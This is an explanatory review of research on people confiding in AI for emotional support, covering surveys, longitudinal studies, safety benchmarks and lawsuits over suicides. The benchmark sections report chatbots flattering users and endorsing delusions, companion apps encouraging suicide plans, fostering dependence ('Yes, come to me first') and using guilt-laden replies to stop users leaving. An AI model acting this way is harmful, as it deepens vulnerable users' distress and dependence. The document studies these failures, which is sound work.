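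The same people can give very different answers about companionship depending on the question. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners and therapists. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words.

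The results also depend on who is surveyed. The study that Gawel describes covers only people who use generative AI. If 60 per cent of all adults used it, a third of those users would be 20 per cent of adults. Online panels may also overstate use, because people who take surveys online are probably readier than others to try new software. Age matters too, since the English survey covers adolescents and the American one covers young adults, who have more freedom to use what they like.

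About four in five of the young Americans who had ever turned to AI for support had done so in the past month. Many of them either do so habitually or have only just started.

Distressed and vulnerable people use AI for support more than others do. Gawel reports that almost half of AI users with severe psychological distress had used it this way, and Sandle reports markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable adolescents. This makes the effects of AI support harder to determine, because the people who use it were worse off to begin with.

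### What company records add

Companies usually count conversations or messages, and their figures are much lower. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million chats involved interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling or companionship, according to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*.

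These figures are compatible with the surveys. Someone who sends 200 messages a week about work and four about their marriage confides in AI, but only about 2 per cent of their messages are about the marriage.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives newer figures. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company kept about 639,000 from different users. Software classified roughly 6 per cent of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The new category includes questions about careers (26 per cent of the requests) and money (11 per cent), so the figure isn't evidence that people confide in Claude twice as often as before. Relationships accounted for 12 per cent of the requests, or about 0.7 per cent of all conversations.

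In 22 per cent of these conversations, people mentioned having sought other support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share must be higher, since people don't always mention this to Claude. Some said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

Anthropic also found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations and 25 per cent of those about relationships, where it often agreed that the other person was in the wrong based on the user's side of a quarrel. The rate was 18 per cent when people pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9 per cent when they didn't. These rates are approximate because another version of Claude did the grading.

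Signs of crisis appear in a small share of use but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show them in a given week. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | People |
|---|---|---|
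| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change the results, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 190 people, more than half of them wrongly. But different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the share who show such signs at some point in a year must be higher than the weekly figure.

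None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people in the general population have suicidal thoughts, and some of them would mention those thoughts to any service they used every day.

### How selection can look like harm

Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and were more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, with a standardised difference of 0.48. The gap was wider among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot. Across the whole sample, however, heavier use was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use may matter more than the amount.

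Companionship from a chatbot didn't seem to make up for a lack of friends. People with small social networks had lower well-being, and the researchers found no evidence that this link was weaker among those who used chatbots for company.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The title of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests that the chatbots may be the cause. A survey at one point in time can't establish that, as a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults shows.

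Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 people are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Using AI doesn't change anyone's score, but 40 per cent of the lonely people use it, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 80 | 80 | 45.0 |
| Don't use AI | 120 | 720 | 34.3 |

A survey would find that AI users are 10.7 points lonelier than non-users, although AI has made nobody lonelier. In a hypothetical neighbouring town, 160 people take up AI regardless of how lonely they are. They start with the same average as everyone else, 34.3, and AI makes each of them 10.7 points lonelier. A survey there would produce the same two averages, 45.0 for users and 34.3 for non-users.

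Researchers could tell the towns apart if they had also surveyed people before anyone used AI. In the first town, the future users would already have averaged 45. The earlier survey could still mislead researchers if something that happened between the surveys, such as losing a job, both made people lonely and led them to confide in AI.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, by many of the same researchers, followed Character.AI users. The team recruited 1,182 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and first surveyed them between September 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 439 completed a second survey an average of 12 months later.

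Both surveys measured interaction intensity, use of chatbots for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters to them. Interaction intensity combined how much time people spent with chatbots, how far chatbots had become part of their routine, and how much they would miss them. People also rated their well-being on six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

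By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used them most heavily at the start were more likely to continue, and a year later they used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. But disclosing more at the start did not predict heavier use later. People may therefore start by using a chatbot a lot for fun and later come to confide in it.

The researchers proposed two pathways from chatbot use to lower well-being. One is continued use, in which people who start out using chatbots heavily keep doing so, and this lowers their well-being. To estimate it, they multiplied two links:

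indirect association = (early use → later use) × (later use → later well-being)

For interaction intensity, the indirect association through continued use is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. The −0.08 is adjusted for people's well-being and chatbot use in the first survey. Someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have a well-being score about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later than someone with average early use. The figure for self-disclosure was −0.02. For companionship, it was −0.02 when based on people's own descriptions of the relationship, and not statistically significant when based on their stated purposes.

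The other pathway is social displacement:

indirect association = (later use → time with people) × (time with people → later well-being)

For interaction intensity, this is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, with the same result for companionship and self-disclosure. All these associations are very small. By comparison, the coefficient linking well-being in the first survey to well-being in the second was about 0.75.

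The timing of the questions is a bigger problem than the size of the results. In both calculations, later chatbot use and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so feeling worse may have led people to use chatbots more. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

The evidence that chatbots displace time with other people is weaker still, because the researchers asked about that time only in the second survey. Heavier users saw less of others, but the researchers don't know whether these users had seen more of them a year earlier. People who have always spent their evenings alone may have more time for chatbots. Three of the six well-being statements also concern loneliness, belonging and support, so the scale partly builds in a link between seeing people and scoring well.

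To check whether timing mattered, the researchers estimated chatbot use between the two surveys by averaging each person's answers with different weights. These averages can't show how much people actually used chatbots in between. Greater estimated use was still associated with lower well-being, but the association weakened as the first survey was given more weight. Recent use may matter most, or people may use chatbots more when they already feel bad.

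About 63 per cent of the original participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them, not because they refused to take part. Still, compared with the original group, the people who came back had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being.

Such losses can make heavy use look worse than it is. If heavy users who felt fine were especially likely to drop out, those who remained would be unusually unhappy. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. This can reduce the bias, but it depends on assumptions about why people left, which researchers cannot check for those who did not return.

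If AI does displace human contact, it affects other people as well as the user. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot, a friend or relative loses company too. Similarly, a peer-support community would lose someone who answers posts if a member confided in AI instead.

Other evidence suggests that many people add AI to their existing sources of help. Sandle reports that English adolescents used it to supplement conventional support rather than replace it. In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, participants saw other people more, but most of them had used AI for work and practical tasks.

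### Which comes first

Folk and Dunn's study is better suited to questions of order, because it surveyed people four times in 12 months. In simplified form, repeated surveys let researchers estimate both directions:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier AI use

later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier loneliness

If *b* is positive, people who use AI more than expected tend to become lonelier afterwards. If *d* is also positive, which is possible, lonelier people tend to increase their use of AI.

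Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study of 2,149 adults with an average age of 40, half of them from the United Kingdom. Of these, 979 completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. People reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. They also answered a broader set of questions about social connection.

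| Measure | Does it predict more chatbot use? | Does chatbot use predict a change in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people used chatbots more four months later | Yes, people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more four months later | No significant change |

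The finding that lonely people turn to AI is better supported than the finding that AI makes them lonelier, which appeared on only one measure, a single question. Answers to that question may have reflected a real change that the broader, more stable measure was too slow to register, or they may have reflected passing moods. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

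In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness the more "surprising and important" result. If loneliness also leads people to use chatbots, the two effects could reinforce each other.

Measuring chatbot use first rules out some alternative explanations, but not a slowly developing problem that could drive both the use and later isolation. A person sinking into depression might turn to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by summer, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about major events, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, to allow for some of these causes. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection, but none of the events preceded greater chatbot use. People don't seem to take up AI companionship mainly in response to a sudden crisis, at least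 not the kinds the study asked about.

### What users say about it

Researchers learn little from fixed survey questions about why someone would tell a chatbot something they had told nobody else. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) looked for reasons in Reddit discussions on AI, mental health and religion. People valued being able to talk at any hour, anonymously, without being judged or burdening anybody.

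Some people used AI to sort out their feelings or think about faith and the meaning of their lives. Others used it to rehearse difficult conversations, which is almost the opposite of displacing human contact if they then have those conversations.

People in the same discussions also described harm, including dependence on AI, unreliable mental health advice, and validation that could strengthen a delusion. Other Reddit members sometimes reassured and sometimes challenged people who had confided in AI. A private exchange with a chatbot can therefore end up being shared with peers, as it was on the Chinese lymphoma forum.

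The study behind HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) also found mixed results, using interviews and an analysis of social media posts. Interviewees said that AI companions validated them and let them practise social situations, but some came to rely on the companions too much or withdrew from people. After people took up a companion, their Reddit posts expressed emotion more openly but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than those of similar, matched users. As in earlier studies of Reddit comments, the matching can't account for troubles that users never posted about.

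Feeling cared for by an AI may also do little to reduce overall loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, averaging about five and a half hours a week. Three-quarters named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. The researchers sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for by the AI and connected to it, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Some had formed a deep bond without believing that the AI had a mind, so reminding users that it is only software may not make them less attached.

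Researchers disagree about what to call such bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people's connections with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the studies don't demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. By that standard, the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for emotional attachment are not known to be addicted. Some may be dependent and unable to cut back, while others may just be fond of a chatbot they could easily give up.

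## Safety tests of AI systems in a supportive role

Researchers rely on safety tests to learn how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, because they can't ethically send those people to an untested chatbot. Surveys can show how many people confide in AI, but not how it responds to them in a crisis.

### How the tests work

In the simplest tests, researchers write a message that a distressed person might send, give it to several models and check each reply against a rule. The replies are easy to compare because every model gets the same message. But a single message doesn't test how a model behaves after hours of conversation, and once researchers publish the messages, developers can train models to pass the tests.

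To test longer conversations, researchers have another LLM play the user. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models from three companies played the same ten users, so the results depend less on how any one model portrays a suicidal person. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated exchanges with simulated users and called only 1 per cent clearly artificial. But a simulated user can't feel relieved or come to harm. Researchers also often instruct it to provoke a failure, so real users may encounter failures much less often than simulated ones do.

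Researchers can also replay real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. They had newer models answer the users' messages and compared the answers with the original replies. This method keeps the detail of real conversations, but the user can't react to the new reply, and the earlier replies in the log come from the original chatbot.

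Most researchers again use an LLM as a judge, and many check a sample of its grades against clinicians' grades with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Two judges who each pass 90 per cent of replies at random will agree 82 per cent of the time, so if they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, κ is only 0.5. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three AI judges had an average κ of 0.73 with individual clinicians, while the clinicians had 0.64 with one another. AI judges can thus agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but clinicians often disagree about what a reply should contain.

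AI judges also make mistakes. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Gemini gave top marks to a warm reply to someone about to self-harm. The reply gave no crisis resources and didn't involve a parent who was present, and a psychologist scored its empathy at zero. Claude made the opposite error, treating an angry outburst as a sign of possible violence.

### The starting point in 2025

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one, the user mentions losing a job and then asks for a fact that could help with a suicide attempt. GPT-4o sympathised about the job and gave the fact, in one case after recommending professional help. Each half of the message looks harmless alone, and a helpful model will answer the question unless it connects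 the two.

GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 16 human therapists. Noni, the 7 Cups chatbot, replied appropriately about 40 per cent of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, Noni expressed sympathy for their "difficult feelings after passing away". But Noni answered only ten messages, so one different reply would have changed its score by 10 percentage points.

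The same researchers tested for stigma with questions from an American social survey. They gave models a description of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75 per cent. Most models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and none showed stigma towards the person with everyday troubles. The stigma probably comes from the human writing the models were trained on.

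A chatbot's answers to questions about colleagues may reveal little about how it would treat a user who mentions a diagnosis, because it has no colleagues. The models tested are also old. DistressBench, which graded replies to people in distress, found that the median current model avoided moralising 98 per cent of the time. That suggests overt blame is rare, but it doesn't rule out prejudice against people with particular conditions.

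### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Leading models are now fairly reliable when someone states their distress outright. According to *Between Help and Harm*, they are more likely to fail when people hint at a risk or ask for information about harmful behaviour. Some replies are also generic or unsuitable for the user's location.

Models often respond kindly to a hint of risk but don't follow it up. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in various configurations with 200 simulated patients, most of whom were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where they ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A model that scores poorly on exploration might comfort the man behind the library without asking what he means by "better off without me".

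DistressBench has a more demanding standard. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, and for each one they edited a checklist of what the reply should do, giving more weight to the most important items:

score = weight of the items the reply satisfies / weight of all items

The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent, and the median was 71.4 per cent. Scores varied greatly by item type.

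| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Provide practical routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row, on disclaimers, matters least because a drafting template put a disclaimer on every checklist, and clinicians agreed poorly about whether replies contained one. The figures for help and calming are more worrying. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3 per cent of the time. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5 per cent still mentioned some route to human help, though often a generic one.

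Longer replies tended to score higher because they had room for more items. Muse Spark 1.2, whose median reply was 747 words, fell from first to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length.

Safety filters can fail too. One model returned nothing in 34.2 per cent of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide. A test that only checks for harmful text would count these empty responses as safe.

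### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose assistants under the same conditions. A model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who had either suicidal thoughts or a definite plan. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns. An AI judge counted harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief, shaming the user or discouraging contact with other people.

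| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 made at least one such mistake in nearly half their conversations. But the companion apps' failures were more serious. When the user had a plan, the apps romanticised or normalised suicide, encouraged the plan or gave information about methods in 71 per cent of conversations. They also shamed users more often at the earlier stage, particularly reserved men.

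Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of conversations but behaved worse once users had a plan, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. A companion app may have instructions to stay in character and keep the user engaged, which could explain some of its failures, but the test can't separate the effects of instructions, training and product design.

The size of these differences depends on a single judge, GPT-5.4, made by the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the paper reports no comparison of the judge's labels with human labels for the same conversations. The users wrote in a Singaporean style, sometimes in Singlish, which some models may understand less well.

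### Agreement that makes things worse

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often like replies that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, which is especially risky when the user's belief is a symptom of illness. If someone with paranoia says that the neighbours are sending signals and the chatbot helps interpret them, the user gains what seems like new evidence for the delusion and returns with more signals. A chatbot that accepts a depressed person's view that nothing will improve may strengthen their hopelessness while sounding sympathetic.

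Weilnhammer and colleagues use the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for exchanges in which a chatbot's replies reinforce a user's vulnerabilities. In their 810 simulated conversations, nine chatbots behaved most worryingly with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and least worryingly with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

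The newer GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-4o in the replayed conversations. It gave replies in the delusional category, which includes endorsing a user's delusion, 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The original chatbots had done so 86.2 per cent of the time, but Moore, Mock and colleagues chose those passages because they contained harmful behaviour, so it is fairer to compare the two reruns with each other. GPT-5.4 helped users towards self-harm or violence in less than 1 per cent of replies.

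A model can improve on one measure and fail on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely encouraged delusions but discouraged harm in only 5 per cent of the replies where it should have. GPT-5.4 failed 58 per cent of the prompts in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that covers exploitation as well as emotional support. GPT-5.5 failed 21.7 per cent and Claude Fable 5 only 2.3 per cent. But GPT-5.5 began its reply with "I believe you" when someone interpreted ordinary household sounds as a threat.

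Some newer models both correct users and agree with them. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noticed that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A frightened user might remember only the opening.

### Safeguards in long conversations

An LLM takes the conversation so far into account when it writes a reply. After 200 messages of treating the user as a misunderstood prophet, a sudden challenge would not fit the pattern. In the replayed conversations, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of the relevant replies, but in 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for similar behaviour earlier in the conversation. The number of messages therefore seems to matter as well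 as their content.

Other results are consistent with this but are harder to interpret. Models in DistressBench scored 74.2 per cent on single messages and 68.5 per cent on conversations of mostly three messages, but the longer cases may have been harder for reasons other than length. The researchers also collected 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges in which testers tried to make one Gemini model fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy.

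Even these conversations are short compared with months of daily use. The replayed tests also leave out the memory features that let a chatbot draw on earlier chats, so they may underestimate the problem. In the simulated conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues studied, concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn, but intervening when it began to escalate could reduce it.

### Encouragement of dependence

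*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reinforce a user's extreme attachment. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users who begin with ordinary requests. For example, Jamie, a student, wants help with his coursework, and Ray, a recently widowed retiree, makes small talk. Depending on the condition, the user then increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses growing affection for it, lets it make decisions and replace other people, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these.

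The simulated user keeps pressing for up to 12 turns, even if the chatbot objects. By the end of the affection condition, for example, the user treats their relationship with the chatbot as one of the most important in their life. Eight models, four users, five conditions and five repetitions gave 800 conversations.

Two AI judges scored every reply on seven behaviours, from 0 (sets a boundary) through 1 (neutral) and 2 (mildly reinforcing) to 3 (actively reinforcing). The researchers combined six of these into an overall score:

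overall = (acceptance of human qualities + reinforcement of affection + reinforcement of dependence) / 3

The table gives the main judge's overall scores, averaged across all conditions, and how fast reinforcement of affection rose when the user applied all three kinds of pressure.

| Model | Overall score | Change in affection score per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
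| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.23 |

These averages are all below the neutral score of 1, partly because they include the control condition. Under combined pressure, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who had begun to depend on it for decisions, "Yes, come to me first". Models from the same company behaved alike regardless of size, so training choices probably matter more.

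The main judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it might have favoured other Claude models. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically, but its highest score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences. Combined pressure significantly raised the scores of six models according to the main judge, but only four according to GPT-5.2. No humans rated the replies, and the test can't show whether such replies make real users more dependent.

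### When users say goodbye

A companion app can also encourage dependence without any pressure from the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers read 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
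|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4 per cent for the five apps that used manipulation, or 31.2 per cent for all six. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. Most of these apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives companies a reason to allow such replies, but the audit can't show that anyone designed them on purpose. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, which shows that a companion app can work without them.

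The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than from enjoyment, and many continued out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to leave.

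*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* proposes that a chatbot's simulated distress exploits people's urge to look after others, the same urge that leads members of a peer group to help someone in real need. The experiment gives this explanation little support. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, and the reply in which the chatbot begged them not to leave had the weakest effect. Guilt may matter more after months with a companion than after 15 minutes with a new one.

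### Human help as the comparison

Human peers also fail people in crisis. *RedditESS* (2025) notes that some human replies are harsh, self-centred or dismissive, and some posts get no reply. An incomplete reply from an AI might be better than a reply like that or none, although no other member is there to correct it.

Few tests give AI systems and people the same task. One exception is the 2025 study with 16 therapists. Another is *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' ratings of possible replies to suicidal people with experts' ratings. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained mental-health professionals, GPT-4o about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about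 as well as untrained school staff. But judging a reply is easier than writing one, and all three models date from 2024.

Clinicians' replies in DistressBench scored 98.7 per cent, but the clinicians could see the checklist and mostly edited AI drafts. Rein and colleagues therefore don't treat the score as a human baseline. None of these studies tested peer supporters.

A fair comparison between AI models and peer communities would have to count unanswered posts, because DistressBench gives an empty reply a score of zero. If 19.5 per cent of a community's posts went unanswered, as Shimgekar and colleagues found on r/SuicideWatch, and the replies to the rest scored 71.4 per cent, the same as the median model, the community's average would be about 57 per cent. A clinician's checklist might also undervalue peers. A reply such as "I did the same for four months" would lose marks for omitting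 a crisis number, though it may persuade the person who posted to keep talking.

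## Deaths, lawsuits and the safeguards that followed

A lawsuit or clinical case report can establish that a chatbot sent a particular message and suggest how it may have contributed to harm, but it can't show how often such harm occurs.

Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Suppose that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had this average risk and that ChatGPT did not change it:

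expected deaths per year = 800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

Some of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt, as others have written in a diary, so several dozen known cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. The list of known cases is also incomplete, since families may never see the conversations.

The complaint in a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations. Early rulings usually decide whether the claims would be valid if those allegations were true, and many cases settle before a court decides whether the allegations are true.

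### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot that played a fictional character, that their conversations had turned romantic and sexual, and that the company had offered the app to minors without adequate safeguards. Character Technologies denied liability and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write.

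In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. According to a George Mason University presentation (2026), a well-developed body of law applies once a court treats a chatbot as a product. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), claims against a company further up the supply chain, in this case Google, could also proceed.

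The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that the family reached a mediated settlement, so a court is unlikely to decide that now. Other families have sued the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Its bankruptcy, which began in October 2026, will normally pause any open suits against it.

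### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, that he came to confide in it instead of friends and family, and that it gave him information that helped him harm himself. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

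The 1,275 figure is hard to interpret, since a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The 377 messages matter more to the parents' case, because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected a risk while the conversations continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material.

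OpenAI responded in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and left out facts about his mental health and circumstances. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

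Both sides' claims could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend help many times over several months and still give dangerous answers in between. A court would have to decide whether, and how much, those answers contributed to the death of someone who may already have been at risk.

In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one court could manage their shared evidence and legal questions. The ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), also paused the cases until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam's father opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in the other three say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

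By July, lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a decision on what caused Adam's death may be years away. The growing number of suits doesn't show that harm is becoming more common, because publicity and earlier rulings also encourage people to sue.

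*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October, after Florida had brought a similar one in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are ways of making users dependent. A state may be able to win a claim about misleading statements without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

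### Delusions that a chatbot reinforced

Clinical reports are more informative than news stories about the same events because doctors can examine the patient and consider other explanations. In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her, "You're not crazy."

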